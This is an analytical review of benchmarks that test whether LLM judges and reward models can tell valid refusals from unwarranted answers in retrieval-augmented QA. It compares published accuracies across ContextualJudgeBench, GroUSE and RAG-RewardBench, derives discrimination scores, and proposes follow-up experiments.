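Xu and colleagues tested 11 models trained as judges and nine general-purpose models. SFRJudge-70B and Skywork-70B in the table below are specialist judges trained from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and OffsetBias-8B is a smaller specialist judge. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Distill are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before responding.

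The accuracies are the consistent accuracies, in percent, that Xu and colleagues report. The discrimination scores and their 95% margins are not in the paper, but come from simple arithmetic on the two accuracies.

| Judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 44.4 ± 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 ± 7.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-3.3-70B | 89.6 | 50.4 | 40.0 ± 7.3 |
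| o3-mini | 95.2 | 34.4 | 29.6 ± 6.5 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 20.0 ± 7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 ± 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.6 | 42.4 | 14.0 ± 8.3 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | −6.4 ± 6.1 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64.8 | 11.2 | −24.0 ± 7.1 |

The top seven judges in the table score clearly above zero, which means they favor refusals more in the split where refusing is correct. No other judge in the study scores above zero by more than its margin of error, and 11 of the 20 judges score below zero.

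Some of these judges may be sensitive to the order of the responses rather than blind to the context. But Skywork-70B's results exactly match those of a context-blind judge that preferred the answer in both orders on 82% of pairs, preferred the refusal in both orders on 11%, and switched with the order on the other 7%. These figures give no sign that it checks whether the context contains the evidence.

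None of the 20 judges scored above 52.0% on the unanswerable questions, although Ragas, an evaluation tool that Xu and colleagues ran for comparison, reached 60.0%. The reasoning models' lead comes almost entirely from the answerable questions. GPT-4o does as well as DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions and slightly better than o1, but it scores about 30 points below both on answerable ones. R1-Distill is Llama-3.3-70B with extra training on reasoning, so comparing those two better isolates the effect of that training. It added 18 points on answerable questions and 8 on unanswerable ones. Reasoning seems to help judges reject invalid refusals more than it helps them accept valid ones.

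This makes a strong judge more reliable when it favours a refusal than when it favours an answer. If half the questions are answerable and half are not, a refusal that o1 prefers in both orders is valid at least 92% of the time (48.4 out of 48.4 + 4.0). An answer that o1 prefers in both orders may be warranted as little as 65% of the time (96.0 out of 96.0 + 51.6). A team could reasonably trust o1 when it favours a refusal and recheck the context when it favours an answer. The 92% minimum does not hold for GPT-4o, because it failed to reject the invalid refusal consistently on 36% of answerable questions.

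Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the written explanations of six judges and asked whether each correct verdict rested on the criterion that the pair was designed to test. Verdicts on refusals and faithfulness generally did, but verdicts on completeness and conciseness often didn't. They didn't give GPT-4o the contexts, so it could confirm that a judge had cited missing information, but not that the judge had looked for it properly.

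### Preference for concrete answers

Xu and colleagues suggest that judges reject valid refusals because of "concreteness bias", a term from *OffsetBias* (2024), a study of what misleads judges. Park, Jwa and colleagues, who wrote the study, ran six judges on existing benchmarks, looked for patterns in their mistakes, and tested each suspected pattern on further examples. They accepted a pattern as a bias only if it consistently lowered the judges' accuracy.

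Park and colleagues define concreteness bias as a tendency to find a response more credible because it contains specific details, such as numbers, technical terms or citations of authorities. The wrong answer about the lakes fits this definition well, since it gives two elevations and a difference in feet. Concreteness bias is a poor explanation for the results on answerable questions, where the refusal about Excel contains more technical detail than the competing answer and the better judges still reject nearly all the refusals. These judges seem to favour responses that attempt an answer, whether or not those contain more detail. Xu and colleagues call this preference a "special case" of concreteness bias, which stretches the original definition.

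Another of the six biases that Park and colleagues describe, "empty reference bias", is closer to the problem that the unanswerable split poses. When a user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, a good response points this out, and a bad one summarises an imaginary text. Judges with this bias tend to prefer the imaginary summary. The unanswerable split is nearly the same, except that one fact is missing instead of the whole text.

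Park and colleagues also tried to remove these biases, which partly tests the explanation. They trained a judge, OffsetBias-8B in the table, on ordinary human preferences plus 8,504 pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing style. On their own test examples, it scored 100% on concreteness bias and 92.3% on empty reference bias. But on ContextualJudgeBench, it chose the valid refusal in both orders only 11.2% of the time, one of the lowest scores in the study.

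So resisting these biases on short prompts didn't carry over to questions with retrieved passages, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because Park and colleagues' test has only 80 examples for all six biases, or about 13 each. OffsetBias-8B is also unusually sensitive to the order of the responses. Across all eight splits of ContextualJudgeBench, its verdict changed with the order on 40.5% of pairs, compared with 13.0% for o1. Some of its failures on valid refusals must therefore come from this sensitivity rather than a steady preference for the invented answer.

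### The order of the responses

Response order can lower a judge's scores, but it can't by itself explain the gap between the two splits, because a judge that chose only by position would do equally badly on answerable and unanswerable questions.

They also published results for a few judges with the responses shown in only one order. o1 did better overall when the right response was always second. In that order, it scored 97.6% on answerable questions, where the wrong choice was an invalid refusal, but only 54.0% on unanswerable ones, where the wrong choice was an unwarranted answer.

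These single-order figures can be misleading because the right response is always in the same place, so a judge that always picked the second response would score 100% on both splits. Averaging over the two orders removes this advantage. The published figures aren't enough to calculate an exact average for each split, but they do set a minimum, because any pair that a judge gets right in one order counts as at least half correct. The discrimination scores then rise to at least 48 for o1, 49 for DeepSeek-R1 and 29 for SFRJudge-70B. SFRJudge-70B gains the most because order affects it heavily on unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on them is 46.0% when the right response comes first, but 32.4% when it has to be right in both orders.

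Reward models, which the order can't affect, settle the matter more directly. Skywork-RM-27B, one of two that Xu and colleagues tested, preferred the right response on 89.6% of answerable questions and 20.8% of unanswerable ones. The gap is at least as large as for most judges that see the two responses together. (The other reward model, Skywork-RM-8B, is no help. All nine of its published figures are identical to DeepSeek-R1's, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

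### Filling the gap from memory

A judge might also prefer an unwarranted answer because the answer matches facts in its training data. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of invented content in model responses, notes that FaithEval adapts many of its items from well-known question-answering datasets, so a judge may have been trained on the questions, source articles or answers. Lake Winnipesaukee is in fact about 504 feet above sea level, so a judge that had learned this in training would rate the wrong response as partly correct.

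Such knowledge isn't supposed to count, since Xu and colleagues' instructions define a faithful response as one whose facts all come from the context. But the instructions don't explicitly tell the judge to ignore its own knowledge.

If recalled facts lead judges to reject valid refusals, judges should prefer the unwarranted answer more often when it matches the answer in the original dataset. This would be easy to check, but Xu and colleagues don't report their results this way. The published scores are weak evidence against the explanation. Smaller models usually know fewer facts, so they should have made fewer errors if recall caused most of them. But GPT-4o-mini chose the valid refusal only 22.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for GPT-4o, and o3-mini did worse than o1. Larger models also read more carefully, though, which could hide the effect of recall.

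A simpler difference between the splits, how much the judge has to check, may matter as much as any of these biases. When the context contains the answer, the judge can use the substantive response to find one matching sentence, but when the answer is missing, it has to check that no sentence supports the response. Plausible material in the context, such as the depth of a lake in feet, makes this harder.

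Xu and colleagues also suspect that judges' training data rarely includes valid refusals. They found that naming refusal validity as the criterion makes many judges more likely to accept both valid and invalid refusals. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, have since built reward models specifically for responses based on retrieved passages.

### Other differences between the splits

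The two splits differ not only in which response is right but also in context length, with contexts for answerable questions more than three times as long. Longer contexts generally made judges less accurate in Xu and colleagues' tests, so length alone should have made the answerable split harder, but judges did much better on it. The gap would therefore probably be larger if the lengths matched, unless judges use length as a clue to which response is right.

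Judges have other possible clues. In the published examples, the answerable question comes with numbered passages and the unanswerable one with continuous encyclopedia text. On answerable questions, a person wrote the right response and a model wrote the wrong one, whereas on unanswerable questions a model wrote both. A judge that preferred human writing would do better on the answerable split, and one that preferred the polish of machine writing would do worse, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of these problems with their matched contexts, but they use them to test the models that answer, not the judges.

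The refusals are also atypical. In LegalRewardBench, the models' refusals averaged 11 or 12 tokens, while the competing answers averaged about 100. A typical refusal was one sentence stating that the context was insufficient.

Refusals in ContextualJudgeBench average 64 to 95 tokens, five to nine times as long as a bare refusal, and they specify exactly what to check. If the context is insufficient, the judge can look for the lake elevations and confirm that they are missing. A bare refusal doesn't specify what to check, and it looks less impressive beside a fluent answer. Judges would probably accept fewer valid bare refusals and find invalid ones easier to reject. ContextualJudgeBench may therefore overstate how well judges handle the short refusals that real systems often give to unanswerable questions, and understate how well they handle short refusals to answerable ones.

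### Scores from 2026

There appear to be no published scores for current frontier models on these two splits. The only 2026 results come from Franzone and colleagues, who tested small open models and a few specialist judges on a held-out fifth of the benchmark. Judging from their percentages, about 44 pairs with answerable questions and 50 with unanswerable ones remained after they removed overlong items.

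For most of the models, Franzone and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the two responses, given the question and context, and counted the more probable one as its choice instead of having it write a verdict. Chance is 50% here, so the results aren't comparable with the consistent accuracies above.

| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
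| Gemma2-2B | 93.0 | 32.0 | 25 ± 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8 | 20.0 | 2 ± 16 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70.0 | 2.0 | −28 ± 13 |

The discrimination scores are again calculated from the published accuracies. Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, shows no detectable sensitivity to whether the context contains the answer, preferring the substantive response about 80% of the time in both splits. Every small open model in the study scored below 40% on the unanswerable questions before further training, so the preference for answering isn't limited to the judges of 2024.

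Gemma2-2B, a much smaller and older model, does better, but probably not because it detects whether the context contains enough information to answer the question. A model assigns higher probability to text that repeats words from the context, as a good answer to an answerable question often does. An invented answer has less to repeat. Comparing probabilities can therefore favour the right response even if the model doesn't assess what the context leaves out.

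Skywork-Reward-8B had a stranger result: it preferred the refusal on 30% of answerable questions, where the refusal was wrong, and on only 2% of unanswerable ones, where it was right. Raw probability doesn't affect its choice, because it is a reward model with its own scores. Ignoring the context would have produced a score near zero, so some other difference between the splits must have made it choose refusals more often when they were wrong. The cause could be that polished machine-written refusals were competing with plainer human answers, but nobody has tested that.

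## Other test designs, and why the same judge scores differently on them

Two benchmarks from late 2024 also test judges on refusals, and the same judges tend to score much higher on them than on ContextualJudgeBench. The largest gaps are among reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 chose the right response on 82.9% of the pairs with unanswerable questions in RAG-RewardBench, one of the two, but on only 23.2% of those in ContextualJudgeBench. A team that saw only one of these figures could conclude either that the model rewards valid refusals or that it penalises them, depending on the benchmark.

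### GroUSE: unit tests for single responses

*GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024), the older of the two benchmarks, tests pointwise judging. Each of its 144 small tests contains a question, some reference passages, one response to grade, and the range of scores that a sound judge could give it. The tests cover nine questions, each in 16 versions with slightly different passages or responses.

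Two of the six scores concern refusals. "Positive acceptance" records whether a response rightly treats an answerable question as answerable, and "negative rejection" whether it rightly treats an unanswerable one as unanswerable. One of the nine questions asks how Pluto and Neptune are related. In one version, the passages explain the relationship (Pluto completes two orbits for every three of Neptune's), but the response claims they don't. The judge should give this invalid refusal the lowest mark for completeness and zero for positive acceptance. In another version, the passages are off topic, so a similar refusal deserves full marks. Some versions contain absurd passages to catch judges that grade from their own knowledge.

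The 16 versions give 72 tests with a warranted answer, 45 with a valid refusal, 18 with an invalid refusal and 9 with an unwarranted answer, so a judge can't pass by always favouring refusals or always favouring answers. But the nine unwarranted answers are easy to spot because each only quotes passages unrelated to the question. None is a plausible answer to a question that the passages nearly cover, which is the hard case for judges in ContextualJudgeBench.

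GPT-4 passed 98.6% of the tests on both refusal measures, slightly more than the human annotators, who passed about 97%. On both measures, Llama-3-70B passed 85.4% and GPT-4o passed 83.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 77.8% on positive acceptance and 61.8% on negative rejection. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o's lower score may be due more to the prompt than to the model, since Muller and colleagues refined their prompt on GPT-4 and reused it for the other GPT models. A judge also passes a test by leaving a measure blank where it doesn't apply, so these rates can't be converted into a discrimination score.

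Two features of this test make the judge's task much easier. Systems must begin a refusal with a set sentence, "No document seems to precisely answer your question", so refusals are easy to recognise. The judge also sees a correct response next to the one it is grading. When the passages lack the answer, that correct response is itself a refusal, so the judge can tell without studying the passages that the question is unanswerable.

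When the researchers removed the correct response, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 92.4% to 31.3% on both refusal measures. (The 98.6% above comes from a prompt that doesn't ask for a written justification.) Some of this fall may be an artefact, because the pipeline infers the two refusal scores from whether GPT-4 leaves the relevance and completeness scores blank, and GPT-4's pass rates on relevance and completeness hardly changed. Even so, GroUSE mostly tests whether a judge can apply a marking scheme when given a reference answer, which someone monitoring a live system rarely has.

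### RAG-RewardBench: responses from real systems

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,485 pairs of responses for testing reward models. Its "appropriate abstain" subset has 217 pairs, for questions whose passages don't contain enough information to answer them. The questions come from three existing datasets: 83 from NQ, 81 from PopQA, and 53 false-premise questions from CRAG.

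Xu and colleagues had a model write responses to order for ContextualJudgeBench. Jin and colleagues instead gave each question and its passages to a range of language models, 24 in all, and collected their responses. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) then scored the responses on qualities such as correctness and faithfulness. Jin and colleagues dropped questions on which the four disagreed too much, averaged the scores, and kept pairs whose averages differed by one to two points, with the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

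This procedure doesn't require the preferred response to be a refusal. A pair could be a clear refusal and a clumsy one, or two answers. If a question has a false premise, the best response may be a substantive one that corrects the mistake. So the 217 pairs may not all compare a valid refusal with an unwarranted answer, and Jin and colleagues don't report how many do.

In their published example, the question is who composed "I Bet". The preferred response, from GPT-4o-mini, says that the passages don't mention the composer. The rejected one, from a small Mistral model, says that it is "very likely Richard Rodgers", because he is credited in the passages with "I Like to Recognize the Tune", but then adds that no passage mentions "I Bet". The judge is therefore comparing a refusal with a guess that is itself partly a refusal, and the guess is so poorly reasoned that a judge could reject it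 without checking the passages.

The subset has no counterpart with answerable questions, where refusing would be wrong. A few such pairs appear elsewhere in the benchmark. In one, the rejected response says there isn't enough information to give Mikhail Baryshnikov's date of birth, then gives it correctly. But the benchmark doesn't score these pairs separately, so it can't yield a discrimination score.

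To check the labels, Jin and colleagues had a graduate-level annotator judge 50 pairs from the subset. The annotator's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' labels, which corresponds to agreement on about 46 of the 50 pairs if each response in a pair was equally likely to be the preferred one. They also found that a reward model's score predicts how well it picks the best of 32 responses, with an average correlation of 0.80, but they tested this only on questions that require several facts, not on refusals.

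The 45 judges in the study scored between 51.8% and 84.8% on the abstain subset, where guessing gives 50%. Two reward models built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models tied for the top score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.8% and GPT-4o scored 72.6%, each averaged over both orders of the two responses.

### The same reward models on both benchmarks

Coman and colleagues ran the same four reward models on both benchmarks. They also reran RAG-RewardBench without the passages, so the models saw only the question and the responses. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the right response higher.

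| Reward model | Abstain subset (Jin and colleagues) | Abstain subset (Coman and colleagues) | Abstain subset, no passages | ContextualJudgeBench, unanswerable | ContextualJudgeBench, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 82.9 | 80.6 | 75.6 | 23.2 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 72.4 | 8.0 | 92.8 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 71.4 | 67.7 | 56.2 | 31.2 | 84.4 |
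| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 12.4 | 78.8 |

Guessing would give 50% in every column. In Coman and colleagues' own runs, each judge's scores on the abstain subset and the unanswerable split differ by 37 to 67 points. The ranking also changes, with Skywork's 8B model second of the four on the abstain subset and last on the unanswerable split. Its discrimination score of 0.8 on ContextualJudgeBench gives no sign that the context affects its choice, yet it gets more than 70% of the abstain pairs right.

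The conflict is less certain for general-purpose models that write a verdict. GPT-4o's 72.6% is an average over two answer orders, while its 52.0% on ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable questions requires the right verdict in both. The two scores would match if its verdict depended on the order for 41% of those pairs, which is high but possible. Order dependence cannot fully explain the gap for Skywork's 70B judge, which scored 74.2% on the abstain subset and 11.2% on the unanswerable split. Even if every pair it failed on the unanswerable split had been order-dependent, its average accuracy there would be only 55.6%.

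### Explanations that don't fit

Because the abstain subset is one-sided, a judge that simply favors refusals would do well on it, so 82.9% isn't proof that a reward model checks the passages. But one-sidedness doesn't explain why the same model picks so few refusals on the other benchmark. The unanswerable split is one-sided in the same direction, so a judge with a fixed preference for refusals, whatever its strength, would score about the same on both.

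Length doesn't explain the higher scores on the abstain subset either. Its preferred responses average about 92 tokens and its rejected ones 103, while in ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable split the two are almost equally long. Judges usually favour longer responses, so this difference should make the abstain subset slightly harder. Its longer prompts should also make it harder. They average about 3,300 tokens including the passages, roughly eight times the length of the contexts in the unanswerable split. These figures are only averages.

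Prompt format matters little for reward models, judging by the first two columns of the table. Two laboratories scored the same models on the same pairs, and their results differ by at most 4.2 points.

The instructions may matter a lot more for judges that write a verdict. The four commercial models that produced the labels also took the test, and did surprisingly badly on labels they had helped to make: 73.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 72.6% for GPT-4o, 64.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 51.8% for GPT-4o-mini, the lowest score in the study. They had followed detailed guidelines and scored responses on separate qualities when labelling, but as judges they had to pick the assistant that "answers the user's question better". Those instructions didn't mention refusals, so a judge could easily take them as a reason to prefer the answer. Each label combines four models' views, so GPT-4o-mini may often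 have been outvoted, but its near-random score suggests that the instructions changed its verdicts as well.

Pairs without a valid refusal probably explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. If Skywork's 27B model chose refusals over answers only 23.2% of the time in the abstain subset too, and got every other kind of pair right, those other pairs would have to make up about 78% of the subset for it to score 82.9%. The false-premise questions make up only 24%. Jin and colleagues have published the data, so anyone could settle this by counting the refusals.

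### Labels made by models

Labeling errors can't easily explain a high score, because random errors lower a good judge's score. Errors would raise the reward models' scores only if they matched the models' preferences.

But bad labels can make a sound judge score poorly. When Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark, they found that they had reused responses in several pairs with contradictory labels, an error that all their checks at the time had missed. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

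A more likely problem with RAG-RewardBench is how the researchers selected the pairs. They kept a pair only if the four models, on average, scored one response at least a point above the other. If a refusal and a fluent but unwarranted answer got similar scores, they dropped the pair. If the unwarranted answer scored clearly higher, the pair could even have entered the benchmark with the wrong label. For ContextualJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues instead decided which response was right when they built each pair, regardless of how models scored it. Their benchmark can therefore include the pairs that models tend to misjudge, which RAG-RewardBench tends to drop or mislabel.

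Jin and colleagues found that reward models became more accurate as the gap between the two scores widened. A figure such as 82.9% therefore depends partly on the gap the researchers chose, and it is weak evidence of how often the model would choose correctly among all the responses that real systems give.

### How the rejected answer goes wrong

This selection would leave the abstain subset with unwarranted answers that already look worse than a refusal, such as the guess about Richard Rodgers. The unwarranted answers in ContextualJudgeBench are often much harder to recognize.

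Coman and colleagues reprint one of its pairs, which asks what "mTOR" stands for. The passage is about ghrelin, a hormone, and never mentions mTOR. The rejected response acknowledges this, then calls mTOR a well-known protein involved in cell survival and correctly says that the letters stand for "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin". The valid refusal explains that the passage doesn't define the term, but it also gives the answer away by referring to "the mechanistic target of rapamycin" when describing what is missing. Skywork's 27B model preferred the rejected response.

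This is a mistake under the rule that only the context counts, but it is a reasonable choice in ordinary conversation, since the answer is correct, relevant and open about where it came from. Reward models learn mostly from general preferences, and a general preference would favour the refusal about "I Bet" and the answer about mTOR. That preference would produce a high score on one benchmark and a low one on the other, without the model checking whether the passages are sufficient.

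The scores without passages fit this account. Skywork's 27B model fell by only 5 points on the abstain subset, from 80.6% to 75.6%, and its 8B model fell by 2.3. Most of the information they needed was in the question and the two responses. InternLM2-20B is an exception. It fell from 67.7% to 56.2%, losing most of its advantage over guessing.

Coman and colleagues expected every reward model to fall towards 50% without the passages if the passages mattered, and they concluded from the small drops that RAG-RewardBench mainly tests general preferences. This reasoning needs correcting for the abstain subset, where removing the passages doesn't change which response is right, because a question with no documents is still unanswerable. A judge that uses the context closely could even improve, since it no longer has to rule out passages that look relevant. The reward models that Coman and colleagues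 trained to use the context did improve on this subset, by 4 to 9 points. So the test shows that a judge can do well without the passages, but a small drop doesn't show that it ignored them.

The difference between natural and synthetic responses may also affect the scores. A model told to write a "convincing" refusal, or to answer at all costs, may produce a style that reward models rarely encounter. The mTOR refusal is long and slightly pompous, while the one about "I Bet" is short and offers further help. But the two benchmarks differ in both style and the quality of their wrong answers, so the published scores can't separate these effects. The evidence points to the responses themselves, probably the plausibility of the rejected answer, with the selection of pairs adding to the effect. This evidence is far from conclusive because it consists of overall scores and a few printed examples.

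### An experiment to separate the causes

A new test could vary one thing at a time. It would start with the contexts from ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable split. Researchers removed the answers from these contexts, but the original datasets still record them. For each question, several ordinary systems would respond as usual, and a model would write more responses on instruction, as in ContextualJudgeBench. Researchers would sort the responses into refusals, true answers and false answers, and pair every refusal with every answer. The refusal would be right in every pair because the context lacks the answer, so no model would need to label anything.

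Reward models make this cheap, because they score each response only once however many pairs it appears in. Three patterns would be informative:

- If reward models reject false answers but prefer true ones, whoever wrote them, the truth of the answer is what matters.
- If they accept natural refusals but not the ones written to order, the style of the refusals is to blame.
- If they do badly on all the pairs and improve only when four other models have selected them, then RAG-RewardBench's selection explains the gap.

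Researchers should also test the reward models on the same responses paired with the original contexts, which still contain the answer, to get a discrimination score for each type of response. That would show whether a reward model with a high score on natural refusals detects that the evidence is missing or merely rewards the way those refusals are worded.

Tests need to control for tone separately, because a system that guesses often says it is unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does this with EMBER, a dataset of 2,000 items. GPT-4o added confident phrases such as "very confidently" or doubtful ones such as "I'm not sure" to answers that other models had written, and each answer also has a neutral version for comparison. The choice of phrases reflects how often language models use them. An answer is equally correct in all three versions, so if a judge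 grades a correct answer lower when it is hedged, the wording must be the reason. An equivalent test for the pair about "I Bet" would delete "very likely" and the closing admission from the guess, then check whether the reward models still prefer the refusal.

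## Experiments that change the judge's instructions or reasoning

A judge may misjudge refusals because of the wording of its instructions, not because it can't read the context. Xu and colleagues checked this by rerunning the same ContextualJudgeBench pairs with different instructions. Their judges all date from early 2025 or before.

### Naming refusal validity as the only criterion

Every judge received the full list of criteria in the main test, but only the criterion that the pair tests in the rerun. For the two refusal splits, this was "refusal validity", which was defined in one sentence as a response correctly refusing if the context lacks enough information to answer the question.

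The table gives some of the results. The result before each arrow is for the full list, and the one after it is for refusal validity alone. Consistent accuracies are in percent, and the discrimination scores are again calculated from them.

| Judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 → 8.4 | 26.4 → 88.4 | 0.8 → −3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 → 0.0 | 43.2 → 93.6 | −28.8 → −6.4 |
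| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 50.0 → 69.2 | 42.0 → 5.6 | −8.0 → −25.2 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 → 69.6 | 32.4 → 36.8 | 20.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.6 → 47.2 | 42.4 → 53.2 | 14.0 → 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-3.3-70B | 89.6 → 77.6 | 50.4 → 47.6 | 40.0 → 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 49.6 | 52.0 → 60.4 | 16.0 → 10.0 |
| o3-mini | 95.2 → 95.6 | 34.4 → 40.4 | 29.6 → 36.0 |
| o1 | 96.0 → 94.8 | 48.4 → 47.2 | 44.4 → 42.0 |
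| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 → 89.2 | 52.0 → 58.4 | 44.0 → 47.6 |

With the shorter prompt, Atla-Selene-8B, a specialist judge trained from Llama-3.1-8B, became 62 points more accurate on unanswerable questions but 66 points less accurate on answerable ones. A test that used only unanswerable questions would show a huge improvement. The judge had switched from usually preferring answers to nearly always preferring refusals, and its discrimination score stayed near zero.

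The result for Llama-3.1-8B is harder to interpret because its discrimination score rose by 22 points, but with the shorter prompt it never chose the warranted answer in both orders. Its verdicts probably only became less dependent on the order, which raises the score of a judge that ignores the context towards zero. Two judges from the Prometheus family gained 24 points each and also stayed well below zero.

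Most of the judges that did use the context did worse after the change. SFRJudge-70B, Llama-3.3-70B and R1-Distill each lost about 14 points and GPT-4o lost 6, while o3-mini gained 6 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 4. If the two runs were independent, a change would have to exceed roughly 9 to 12 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only the three largest losses do. The true margin is probably narrower because both runs used the same pairs, but calculating it would require the verdicts on each pair. DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.4 points on unanswerable questions and lost 2.8 on answerable ones, which is the pattern one would hope for, but the net gain is too small to rely on.

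Xu and colleagues report that unanswerable questions were among the splits that benefited most from naming the criterion, and conclude that specific prompting can partly reduce the bias towards concrete answers. The results on answerable questions don't support that conclusion. Averaged over all 20 judges, naming the criterion raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.1% to 46.2% but lowered it on answerable questions from 63.6% to 50.0%. The average discrimination score barely changed, from −3.3 to −3.8.

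The wording may explain this result. The shorter prompt defines a correct refusal but omits that refusing is wrong when the context contains the answer, so a judge could easily read it as an instruction to look for the response that refuses. The full list has the same gap, but it also includes an instruction to value completeness, which counts against a needless refusal. An obvious next test is a prompt stating that a refusal is correct when the context lacks the answer and wrong when the context contains it.

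Even the direction of the shift is hard to predict. Self-taught-evaluator-70B shifted sharply towards favouring answers, while three specialist judges that give a verdict without an explanation barely changed, gaining between 1.6 and 7.2 points on unanswerable questions. A team that rewrites its grading prompt therefore has to retest the judge on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Checking each response first, or writing a rubric

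Another prompt made the judge work in steps. The judge had to decide whether response A was faithful to the context, give its reasoning and write "yes" or "no", then do the same for response B. If only one response was faithful, that response won. Otherwise, it moved on to the remaining criteria.

This structured prompt made little difference to most judges. Xu and colleagues suggest the unfamiliar format may have cancelled out any benefit. They charted the results as averages over judges and over splits, which could hide opposite shifts on the two refusal splits.

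The steps also require the judge to assess each response but not to state whether the context is sufficient, which is the most important question for refusals. On an answerable question, the judge could reasonably call a needless refusal faithful, since a refusal contains few facts to check, and would then have to reject it as incomplete.

Newer judges let many needless refusals pass when asked only about errors. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, had models answer questions from passages with a planted false fact. They then asked GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to check each response against the original passages and flag any factual error. Some responses refused or called the evidence insufficient. The original passages contained the answer, so these refusals were invalid for the context the judges saw. The judges flagged them only 34.6% of the time, excluding the few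 that also repeated the false fact.

That is consistent with the judges' task, because refusing to answer isn't necessarily a factual error. A human reviewer found no missed errors among 31 unflagged responses of various kinds. But a team that used those flags as its only measure of quality would miss most needless refusals.

Xu and colleagues had better luck with prompts that make the judge plan its evaluation. They tried three existing methods on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

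- EvalPlanner's prompt, which has the judge write a rubric for the particular question before comparing the responses;
- GEval, which also starts with a rubric and then takes a majority vote over several verdicts;
- RevisEval, which revises one of the two responses into a reference answer and compares both with it.

| Method | GPT-4o: answerable / unanswerable | Score | GPT-4o-mini: answerable / unanswerable | Score |
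|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list only | 64.0 / 52.0 | 16.0 | 71.2 / 22.8 | −6.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 76.0 / 57.6 | 33.6 | 84.0 / 20.8 | 4.8 |
| GEval | 78.0 / 58.8 | 36.8 | 78.8 / 28.8 | 7.6 |
| RevisEval | 72.0 / 49.6 | 21.6 | 90.8 / 12.8 | 3.6 |

With either rubric method, GPT-4o improved on both kinds of question, and its discrimination score roughly doubled. About two thirds of the gain came from answerable questions. This is the clearest case in these experiments of better instructions helping a judge tell valid refusals from substantive answers. EvalPlanner, which doesn't use repeated verdicts, did nearly as well as GEval, so the rubric probably matters more than the voting.

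GPT-4o-mini gained less and ended close to zero. RevisEval pushed it further towards answers, perhaps because a model that favours answers also tends to write an answer as its reference. Xu and colleagues conclude that writing a rubric helps only models above a certain level of ability.

### Deciding sufficiency before comparing the responses

A more direct fix would be to ask the judge whether the context is sufficient before showing it any response. Code could then select the refusal if the context is insufficient and the answer if it is sufficient. A fluent answer couldn't sway the judge's decision about the context, because the judge wouldn't have seen the answer yet.

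*The RAT* (2026), which presents a statistical model for evaluating RAG systems, uses part of this design. The judge uses one prompt to decide only whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question, and a separate one to decide whether the answer is relevant. But neither prompt mentions refusals, and the second includes an instruction to consider whether the answer covers every aspect of the question. A valid refusal would probably fail that test, so someone would still have to combine the two verdicts with a rule like the one above.

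No published experiment appears to add such a step to a pairwise judge and measure the effect on both kinds of refusal. Earlier results suggest roughly what it could achieve. If the judge always recognises a refusal, its accuracy on each kind of question equals the accuracy of the sufficiency decision. On the 115 difficult question-context pairs that Joren and colleagues used, Gemini 1.5 Pro made four mistakes in each direction. If half the contexts were sufficient, that would give a discrimination score of about 86, against 44 for o1 on ContextualJudgeBench. The items differ, and consistent accuracy is a stricter measure, but the gap is large enough to justify the experiment.

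The main risk is that a wrong decision about whether the context is sufficient determines the verdict. The same model marked 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts as insufficient, although that benchmark labels them answerable. If the labels are right, the two-step judge would prefer needless refusals on more than half of those questions. Hiding the responses also makes the first decision harder, because a proposed answer can help the judge find the sentence that supports it. One compromise is to let the judge revise its first decision after reading the responses, but only if it quotes the supporting passage.

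### Repeated votes and panels

Xu and colleagues also tested whether more verdicts would help. In one experiment, they sampled each of six specialist judges ten times and took the majority verdict. In another, they formed two panels of three judges, one of small models and one of 70-billion-parameter models. Repeated sampling had little effect, and the panels rarely beat their best member.

Voting removes random mistakes but strengthens a shared preference. Suppose three judges each pick the right response on 90% of answerable questions and 30% of unanswerable ones, and their mistakes are independent. If each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

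3p²(1 − p) + p³

The panel scores 97.2% on answerable questions and 21.6% on unanswerable ones. Its discrimination score falls from 20 to 18.8, and it is worse than its members at accepting valid refusals.

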